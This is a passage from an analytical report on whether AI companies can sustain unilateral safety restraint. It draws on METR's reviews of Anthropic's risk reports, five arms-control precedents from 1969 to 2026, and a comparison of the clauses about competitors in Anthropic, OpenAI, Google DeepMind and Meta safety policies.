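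But the reviewers could not confirm that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one, which greatly limits what a favourable conclusion can show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the risk is high, and that a review comes out favourable 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low. If it also comes out favourable 60 per cent of the time when the risk is high, a favourable review lowers the outsider's estimate only to about 7 per cent. If it came out favourable just 10 per cent of the time when the risk is high, the estimate would fall to about 1 per cent.

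The conclusion may also go out of date quickly. An argument that rests on a model's limited abilities gets weaker with each more capable model, while safeguards can keep working as models improve.

### What deeper access added

On November 5, METR published its first findings from high-access work, on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This is close to what a rival would most like to know. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the company's private report was less definite, putting the central estimate just below two and adding that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would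 have been more informative to the public.

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but misleading about how close the threshold was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a limit takes effect at a threshold, whoever decides when a model has reached it has considerable control over the limit. An outside evaluator can at least tell the public when that decision was close.

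METR had already influenced an earlier Anthropic report, published in February. In May, METR (2026) found that the report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and it published a second version of its review in which it expected changes to the report.

The November work also ran into the problem that Coe and Vaynman described. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. Withholding such information makes sense for a company that wants the race to slow down, but also for one protecting its lead, and readers without the evidence can't easily tell which aim led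 to a given redaction.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the discussion of verification assumes more than the science can yet support. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and that investigators should produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and independent scientists could judge the evaluators' work. The argument is strongest for broad claims such as "the risk is low". A narrower promise, such as waiting for a test before releasing a model, is much easier to check, and an evaluator could confirm it while publishing very little.

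Anthropic would learn nothing about its rivals' progress by being completely open about its own. An evaluator that worked inside several companies could help by reporting whether each was keeping to a common limit, without revealing that company's methods. METR has some experience inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It says one of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring, in a study published in March, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, in a study published in October. Both exercises were short, and neither measured whether the company was keeping to a limit on speed.

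The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require the leading AI companies to admit embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) also proposes requiring them by law. Such a law would let American companies learn more about whether their domestic competitors were restrained, but they would still have to estimate Chinese developers' progress largely from the outside.

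## What arms control shows

Long before AI companies faced a similar choice, states limited their own weapons while their rivals did not. Some of the archives have since opened, so historians can compare what leaders announced with what their officials wrote in private. In five cases between 1969 and 2026, the rival's response ranged from a secret build-up to matching cuts within eight days.

### Biological weapons, 1969

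On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defensive work such as immunization. He added toxins to the ban in February 1970, and by 1973 the army had destroyed its stocks.

Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, did not think highly of. The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* lists a 1969 memorandum in which Laird asked for an immediate review of the chemical and biological programmes. Officials considered germ weapons slow and unpredictable, and worried that poorer states would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed and wanted to keep an offensive option.

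The United States also kept other ways to retaliate. Nixon retained chemical weapons to deter chemical attack and to respond if deterrence failed, according to the memorandum that recorded the decision, *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*. The decision did not affect the nuclear arsenal, and Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

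The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which bound both sides but provided for no inspections, and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From about 1974, an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran laboratories and factories that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox for the military. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the true scale of the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, only after the director of one of its institutes defected in 1989.

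It is hard to say how far the American decision caused this growth. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, and Russia still keeps the main military files closed. In their 2012 history of the programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas credit much of its expansion to Soviet biologists, above all Yuri Ovchinnikov, who persuaded the leadership that new genetic techniques could produce better weapons.

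Many Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating. The United States had turned its laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland over to cancer research, but that couldn't prove there was no secret laboratory elsewhere. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that the FBI had used a double agent to feed Moscow false stories of a hidden American programme. If so, the FBI was giving Moscow reason to doubt a limit that the United States was keeping.

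The United States has kept its renunciation of biological weapons for 57 years, apart from a small breach by the CIA, which held on to about 11 grams of shellfish toxin until 1975. The renunciation did not noticeably weaken the country, because the US never depended on these weapons for deterrence. But it didn't stop the Soviet programme. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to that programme in 1992, though Russia never opened its military biological sites to foreign inspectors. In recent years the US government has repeatedly accused Russia of still having an offensive programme, which Russia denies. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors.

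### The Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. The halt prevented Soviet scientists from testing new warhead designs, but Gorbachev kept the existing arsenal and the test sites. He extended the moratorium several times, much as Osgood recommended in his GRIT strategy.

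The United States refused to join the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests. It cited the difficulty of verifying compliance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. It also said it needed more tests to check that its weapons worked, the newspaper reported in *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*.

The objection about verification weakened over time. Time magazine reported that Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on 5 December 1985 and offered to admit American inspectors if the United States stopped testing too. In the summer of 1986, American scientists working with a private environmental group set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The United States kept testing, which suggests that it wanted the tests more than it feared Soviet cheating.

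Many in the West regarded the moratorium as propaganda. Gorbachev complained about this to visiting members of Congress in April 1986. In the conversation, quoted by the National Security Archive, he asked why the United States didn't test his intentions by accepting his proposals. A week later, after another American nuclear test, the Soviet government announced that it no longer felt bound by the moratorium. Western diplomats quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* thought Gorbachev was trying to sway public opinion rather than the US government. But he did not resume testing, and after the Chernobyl disaster later that month he extended the moratorium again.

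Gorbachev was also under some pressure at home. FBIS (1986), a US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, noticed that he made unusual efforts in August to justify to the Soviet public the latest extension of the moratorium. In December, seven senior officials, including the defence minister, the foreign minister and the head of the KGB, secretly proposed to start testing again. In their memorandum, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1986), they counted 23 American tests during the moratorium and warned that continuing to abstain might harm Soviet security.

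The same officials thought the moratorium had been politically valuable and tried to preserve that value. They recommended waiting for the first American test of 1987 before resuming, testing at about the same rate as before the moratorium, and offering to stop again whenever the United States did. The United States tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February, after a break of almost 19 months. The Soviet Union had carried out 16 tests by mid-September.

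The United States carried out fewer tests in 1986 than in 1984, so it did not exploit the Soviet moratorium by testing faster. The Soviet Union's loss was therefore nearly all direct, in the sense used earlier. It lost mainly what it would have learned from its own tests, and very little because of the American response.

Gorbachev's second attempt, in October 1991, was much more successful. The Cold War was ending, and in 1992 Congress voted to suspend American tests. The United States last tested in September of that year. Russia has not tested since the Soviet Union collapsed, and China stopped in 1996, when the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the treaty has 188 signatures but is not in force because nine of the states that must ratify it have not done so.

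This informal halt has lasted three decades but is now in some danger. In late 2025, the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny. The United States has since alleged that China carried out a very small test in June 2020, but the Arms Control Association notes that the available seismic data are inconclusive. Inspectors could visit the site at short notice only if the test ban treaty were in force.

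The United States is trying to get better at detecting such tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment that used ordinary explosives to imitate a "decoupled" test, in which a large underground cavity muffles the shock.

The United States also has selfish reasons to want the halt in full nuclear tests to continue. It carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions and can draw on the results. Experts interviewed for Losey's *Experts* (2025) agreed that other countries would follow if the United States resumed full tests, which would give them a chance to catch up.

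### The presidential nuclear initiatives, 1991

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including roughly 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads. He also withdrew tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and took strategic bombers off alert. Bush invited the Soviet Union to respond but didn't wait for a treaty. The previous agreement on strategic weapons had taken nine years to negotiate.

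Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar cuts, and in some respects went further. The History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) describes transcripts of his telephone calls with President Bush at the time. In November, the CIA estimated that Gorbachev would destroy almost 75 per cent of Soviet tactical warheads if he carried out his pledges, but it doubted that he could, according to the analysis reproduced by the Center for History and New Media.

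Bush and Gorbachev were both giving up weapons that had become a liability. American short-range missiles in West Germany would have landed mostly in East Germany, Poland or Czechoslovakia, which were no longer enemies. Gorbachev had even stronger reasons to give up his. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, find that he was particularly worried about control of tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus, where nationalist movements were challenging Soviet rule. Bush's offer let him bring these weapons back to Russia as part of a mutual reduction, and by May 1992 Russia had removed all tactical nuclear weapons from the other former Soviet republics.

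This is the closest of the five cases to a stag hunt, since the Soviet side preferred to match American restraint. Bush's move probably still made a difference. Gorbachev could have withdrawn the weapons alone, but his generals would have found that harder to accept, and the Soviet Union might have collapsed before a negotiation was finished.

Each side kept many weapons in reserve. The United States kept its strategic arsenal and nuclear bombs for aircraft in Europe. It also stored warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles until 2010, when, as Sokov and Potter explain, a policy review declared them redundant. Neither side could inspect the other's stores, though American officials could see some of the withdrawals and later helped pay for the safe transport of Russian warheads.

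Russia reciprocated only in part. American officials have complained for years that it did not carry out all its pledges, which is difficult to settle without inspections. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that Russia had about 1,500 tactical warheads and the United States had about 200. Russia said in 2023 that it had started moving some of its tactical warheads to Belarus. Congress has ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy, which would reverse part of Bush's initiative if submarines start carrying it in the 2030s. The American ground-launched weapons have been gone for over 30 years, but other parts of the arrangement are weakening.

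### The INF Treaty after Russia's breach

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 limited both sides at first. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors watched the two countries destroy 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Inspections ended in 2001, and China never joined the treaty.

Russia became unhappy with the treaty fairly early, partly because several of its neighbours were building the missiles it had given up. By March 2005, according to a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, the Russian defence minister had raised a possible Russian withdrawal with his American counterpart. In July 2014, the United States formally accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the accusation. In 2017, American officials said Russia had begun to deploy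 the missile.

The United States kept to the INF Treaty for four and a half years after publicly concluding that Russia was violating it. It gave up less than it might seem, because the treaty covered only ground-based missiles and the United States had plenty on ships and aircraft. To deploy new ground-based missiles in Europe, it would also have needed a country willing to host them. Staying in the treaty let the United States press Russia to comply while keeping its allies on its side.

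China's missiles gradually weakened the case for the United States to stay in the INF Treaty. Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a party. Land-based missiles are more useful to the United States in the Pacific, where ships within range of China are increasingly vulnerable. The Trump administration cited both Russia and China when it decided to leave. It suspended its obligations in February 2019, withdrew on 2 August, and tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later.

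Russia then announced its own moratorium, saying it would not deploy such missiles in any region until the United States did. The United States and its NATO allies dismissed the offer because they believed Russia had already deployed the banned missile. In April 2024, the US Army sent a launcher for intermediate-range missiles to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there.

That November, Russia fired a new medium-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. *Russia's New Oreshnik Ballistic Missile*, from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, calls this a test under combat conditions. Russia declared its moratorium over in August 2025, blaming American deployments. In December, Belarus announced that the Oreshnik was on duty there.

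Nobody has replaced the treaty. In November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and made no arms-control commitments. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, add that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. China would find a common limit more attractive if it could catch up first, but the states ahead of it don't want it to catch up.

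### Anti-satellite missile tests, 2022

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. The explosion left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and the crew of the International Space Station, two of them Russian, had to take shelter. China had created a larger cloud of debris in 2007. The United States and India had also shot down satellites.

On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. The pledge covered only tests, so it did not rule out destroying an enemy satellite in war. The United States kept missile interceptors that could hit a satellite, as one had in 2008, and could still test them against targets that were not in orbit. It could also keep developing ways to jam satellites.

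Compliance is unusually easy to check because radars in several countries can track the debris from a violation. But a state could learn most of what it needs to know without creating debris, for instance by deliberately missing the target.

Nearly 40 states had made the same pledge by the end of 2023, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but most of them had no such weapon to test. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained, so none of the other three states that had destroyed a satellite with a missile accepted the limit. Russia and China said they wanted a treaty on weapons in space instead. In 2024, American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. The pledge did not cover such a weapon, which would be a much greater danger to everyone's spacecraft.

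Still, no further destructive test was publicly known by the start of 2026, and the United States had not publicly withdrawn its pledge. The pledge may have had little to do with other states' restraint, however. China had avoided tests that leave long-lived debris since 2007, well before the pledge, and it now has a space station to protect. Destructive tests were also rare before the pledge, so a few years without one is weak evidence that it influenced other states.

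### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Given up | Kept in reserve | What the rival could see | What the rival did | How long the restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological weapons** | All offensive weapons and research | Nuclear and chemical weapons, defensive research | Closed laboratories, but not the absence of secret ones | Signed a treaty and secretly expanded | 57 years so far |
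| **Soviet test moratorium** | All nuclear tests | Arsenal and test sites | Most tests, through seismometers | Continued testing at about its usual rate | Almost 19 months |
| **1991 initiatives** | Ground-launched short-range weapons, tactical weapons at sea | Strategic weapons, bombs in Europe | Some withdrawals, but not the stores | Announced similar cuts within eight days | Over 30 years for American ground-launched weapons |
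| **INF Treaty after 2014** | Ground-launched intermediate-range missiles | Missiles on ships and aircraft | Whether large numbers were deployed | Russia deployed a banned missile, and China, never bound, built many | Four and a half years |
| **Anti-satellite tests** | Destructive missile tests | Interceptors, jamming, other tests | Debris from any breach | Russia and China refused to join, but no new test was known by early 2026 | Since April 2022 |

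One possible explanation is that restraint lasts when a country gives up something of little military value to it. This fits all five cases reasonably well. The United States had no great need for biological weapons, nuclear artillery or destructive anti-satellite tests, and it has stuck to those limits. Soviet officials thought nuclear tests mattered to their security, and they resumed them within two years. The INF Treaty is the most informative case because the value of the missiles changed. The United States tolerated a Russian breach while it had good alternatives in Europe, and left the treaty once it wanted land-based missiles in the Pacific.

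This explanation could become circular, because it's easy to decide afterwards that a weapon was useless if its owner never wanted it back. Better evidence comes from before the outcome was known, such as Laird's request for a review in 1969 or the Soviet officials' warning in 1986. The Joint Chiefs' support for biological weapons is some evidence the other way. The available alternatives also seem to matter more than the weapon's value by itself, since a biological arsenal would have been worth much more to a country without nuclear weapons.

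A second explanation is that rivals reciprocate when restraint also serves them. Gorbachev wanted tactical weapons out of the Caucasus, so he matched Bush's cuts. Reagan's government wanted to keep testing, so it didn't match Gorbachev's moratorium, even after he offered inspections. Soviet leaders thought biological weapons could be useful, and they expanded production although their rival had stopped and they had promised restraint in the biological convention. The anti-satellite pledge fits this explanation less well. Russia and China have satellites to protect and would benefit from less debris, but they did not want to endorse an American proposal that left other American space weapons alone. A rival can therefore practise restraint without joining a pledge.

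The 1991 initiatives suggest that going first can achieve something even if rivals do only what already suits them, because Bush's announcement gave Gorbachev a reason to act quickly and something to show his generals. But this is a single case, from a time when the Soviet Union was collapsing and the two governments were on unusually good terms. Either could explain Gorbachev's response as well as Bush's initiative does. None of the five cases clearly shows restraint persuading a hostile and confident rival to give up something it valued.

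The cases also do not show that weapons are generally strategic substitutes, with one side building more because the other builds less. Rivals more often carried on with what they already wanted to do. The Soviet biological programme is the best candidate for substitution, but even its growth had other causes. The United States did not test faster during the Soviet moratorium, and Russia's interest in intermediate-range missiles had a lot to do with its other neighbours.

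### Which limits enter the record

States choose which limits to announce, and they mostly choose easy ones, which require them to give up little. This makes restraint look more durable than it would be if they also gave up things they badly wanted. Suppose states consider 100 possible limits, 20 easy and 80 hard, and adopt 10 of the easy ones and 4 of the hard ones. If 9 of the easy limits and 1 of the hard ones last, a historian will find that 71 per cent of the adopted limits lasted. But a government considering a hard limit should expect a success rate of 25 per cent.

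The record also favours famous cases. The 1991 initiatives are well known because they worked, and the Soviet biological programme because it was a scandal, while cases in which little happened are written about less. Some restraint never becomes public, as when a state quietly decides not to build a weapon and its rival never learns there was any restraint to match. And with only five cases, four of them mainly about Washington and Moscow, we cannot separate the effect of the weapon's value from the effect of relations between the two governments.

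### Weapons and commercial technology

A government that gives up a weapon saves money. Nuclear artillery brought in no revenue, and the United States could go without it for decades with no noticeable loss in peacetime. An AI company that delays a model loses sales immediately and may lose the investors who would have funded the next one. In every case above, the restrained state remained a great power while it kept the limit, but great powers, unlike companies, do not depend on sales to survive. The cases are therefore weak evidence about whether a company can stay viable under a self-imposed limit.

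Deterrence is also hard for AI companies to copy. The United States could give up biological weapons because it could threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who used them. A company whose rival releases a reckless model has no comparable threat, and profits from other products can only offset some of the lost business. An old warhead can also deter an enemy almost as well as a new one, whereas customers may abandon an AI model within months of a better one appearing.

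However, companies have some advantages over states. Courts and regulators can restrain a company's domestic rivals, while no authority could restrain the Soviet Union. Customers may pay extra for a careful product, and a company can resume a delayed release much faster than most states could rebuild an arsenal.

Of the five technologies, biology is probably the most like AI. The same fermenters can make vaccines or anthrax, much as the same chips can run a model for customers or train a new one. Biopreparat hid its work behind a civilian purpose for about 15 years. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test by its seismic waves and a destroyed satellite by its debris, but a rival's laboratory may look the same from outside whether or not it is keeping to a limit.

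## What AI companies' safety policies say about rivals

Many AI companies have written safety policies, which list dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the precautions the company will take if it does. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Some of these policies also explain what the company will do if a rival doesn't take the same precautions.

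### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) originally sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model reached ASL-3 if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic (2023) promised to stop training more capable models or delay their release if the safeguards for the next level weren't ready in time. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

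The first version of Anthropic's policy made very little allowance for rivals. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would ignore other companies' language models when judging how much danger its own model added. Even if other models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's to pose one too. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic might then loosen its limits, but only after consulting governments.

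Williams and Freund say a much broader exception dates from the second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it is a single footnote near the end. It applies if another developer passes or is about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangers the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because it would add only a little to the risk. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

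This reasoning becomes a problem when several companies use it at once. Suppose one reckless developer creates a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and four careful ones would each add an independent 1 per cent chance by loosening their limits. Each can truthfully say that its own contribution is small, but if all four loosen their limits, the total risk rises to almost 14 per cent.

### Version 3.0

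On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, in which it no longer promises a pause whenever safeguards fall behind. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first category includes keeping its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons and publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic will also publish a list of safety goals, but it describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

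The recommendations for the industry are more demanding. For example, they would require developers of the most capable models to protect those models from theft by well-resourced states. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. It had found it surprisingly hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US government had become less interested in regulating AI, and one company alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considered the highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible".

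Williams and Freund point out that the new policy also reverses the starting point. The old policy began with strict limits that Anthropic could relax if its rivals were careless. The new one begins with looser limits that Anthropic will tighten if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. Two companies with the old kind of policy would each start out restrained, but two with the new kind might each wait for the other to show restraint first, much as two players using tit-for-tat keep racing once they have begun.

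### Three promises about competitors

Appendix A of the new policy describes three situations in which rivals' conduct affects what Anthropic will do. Four revisions between April and July 2026 left these promises essentially unchanged. In the wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, they are:

- **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
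- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will delay its own highly capable models until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- **General upleveling.** There is strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better precaution, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

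Only the first two promises can therefore force a delay, and both apply only to highly capable models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if models normally improved by a factor of 9 in a year, they would have to improve by a factor of about 81. A model that met neither test would not trigger either promise, even if it could help someone build a biological weapon.

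The promises also leave a large gap:

| Anthropic has a highly capable model, and... | Must it delay if its own safety case is weak? |
|---|---|
| no competitor is close | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| every close competitor is demonstrably careful | Yes, until it matches them |
| a close competitor is careless | No |
| it cannot tell how careful its close competitors are | No |

A one-sided constraint matters most in the situation in the third row. The fourth may be the most common, since Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to know which scenario applies. Requiring strong evidence about every competitor is also a high standard. Suppose four rivals are close, and Anthropic thinks each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being careful. The chance that all four are careful is then 41 per cent. That is well short of strong evidence, but it would be enough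 in the stag hunt described earlier, where a player should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other side will.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's safety policy added a statement that the company can still pause in other circumstances, and in version 3.4 Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic described the addition as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause, and the statement doesn't require it to do so.

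Anthropic's policy makes it harder for the company to justify going ahead by pointing to other companies' risks. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the industry is high, and justifies continuing partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain the benefits of continuing. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. But the board can change the policy itself without the trust's approval, as long as it consults the trust first, and a change can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it.

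### What other companies promise

OpenAI may also adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). It must first confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that this exception drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

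As written, OpenAI's exception is stricter than the one in Anthropic's second version. It depends on a rival's release, which outsiders can confirm, whereas Anthropic's could apply when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. OpenAI must also stay safer than the rival, but that requires little if the rival has hardly any safeguards. Most of the protection comes from the requirement not to increase overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

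The exception loosens a policy that otherwise sets real limits. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a "Critical" model, it also requires safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical models. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026, when an unreleased model reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company paused some development, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that it was preparing another version of the framework.

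Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a broader condition. The February 2025 version recommended its precautions to the whole industry, and warned that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether similar organisations adopted them too. It didn't specify how careless a rival would have to be before Google DeepMind might relax its precautions, or how far the company might relax them. Anthropic took a similar position a year later, but gave more detail about what it would do in each case.

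In its *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" certain catastrophes, such as the spread of a dangerous biological weapon. A model doesn't uniquely enable something that a rival's model already makes possible, so Meta's definition of danger seems to depend on what its rivals do. The first RSP ruled out this kind of comparison.

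| Policy | How a rival's conduct can weaken the limit | Lower bound on the company's precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, 2023** | Only in an extreme emergency | None stated for the emergency |
| **Anthropic, 2025** | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | None stated |
| **OpenAI, 2025** | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Safer than the rival, with no meaningful increase in overall risk |
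| **Google DeepMind, 2025** | Similar organisations don't adopt similar precautions | None stated |
| **Meta, 2025** | A rival's model already makes the same harm possible | None stated |
| **Anthropic, 2026** | A close rival is careless, or its precautions are unknown | Existing ASL-3 protections |

These exceptions may have spread from one company to another, but they also have a common source. METR, which developed the idea of such policies, suggested in September 2023 that companies reserve the right to continue development if others were creating unacceptable risks. If a company used this exception, METR wanted it to say openly that its own development was no longer safe.

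### Karnofsky's defence of the new policy

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0, had pushed for the change for about a year. He accepts that Anthropic let people believe its promise was more binding than it was, but he thinks the promise was a mistake.

Karnofsky argues, among other things, that the commitment distorted Anthropic's judgement. If the company had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have needed security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this within about two years except by pausing development or slowing it severely. The staff who assessed the models therefore felt great pressure to conclude that they had not crossed the threshold, though he doesn't think they reached any unreasonable conclusions.

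Anthropic's publications at the time offer some support for this. Two weeks before version 3.0, it announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the lower of two thresholds for automating AI research. It added that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out, and that its assessment relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the lower threshold would not have required a pause, since Anthropic already had the necessary security, but crossing the higher one would have required security it didn't have.

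The new policy reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. The company may still have to delay if it finds that a model is highly capable, so it still has a reason to avoid that finding. It also has a new reason to conclude that a rival is close behind or careless, because either conclusion would release it from its promise to delay.

Karnofsky also argues that one company pausing alone would achieve little. He expects a long period in which a company can't show that its models are safe but can't convince others that they are dangerous either. His main example is biology, where Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, even after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks Anthropic would have looked alarmist if it had stopped development on such evidence.

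Williams and Freund are more optimistic about a pause. They think it would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted collective action, whereas a report that admits high risk while defending a release would attract less attention. Karnofsky also considers mainly the effect on public opinion. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone reduces the risk even if it persuades nobody. But a very strict limit leaves the lab almost no chance of winning, which is the outcome Anthropic says it wants to avoid.

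Karnofsky's third argument is that some companies not far behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. He seems to mean that these companies don't want mutual restraint, so Anthropic could not persuade them by going first. This is plausible for a company that hopes to catch up, but he doesn't name the companies, so the claim is hard to test.

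He also doubted that any leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's pause six months later is a partial counterexample. OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing once a model reached the Critical level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But OpenAI stopped only part of its development, and the length of the pause is unclear. Fortune described a two-week pause, while eWeek reported a day later that OpenAI had not said when it would resume its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

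### Did Anthropic drop the promise before it could bind?

Critics of version 3.0 complain that Anthropic abandoned its promise just as it was about to become hard to keep. The policy's text partly supports them. Anthropic justifies the change by describing a world in which one developer pauses while others race ahead with weak safeguards, but adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the promise before it had to choose between a long pause and keeping up with its rivals.

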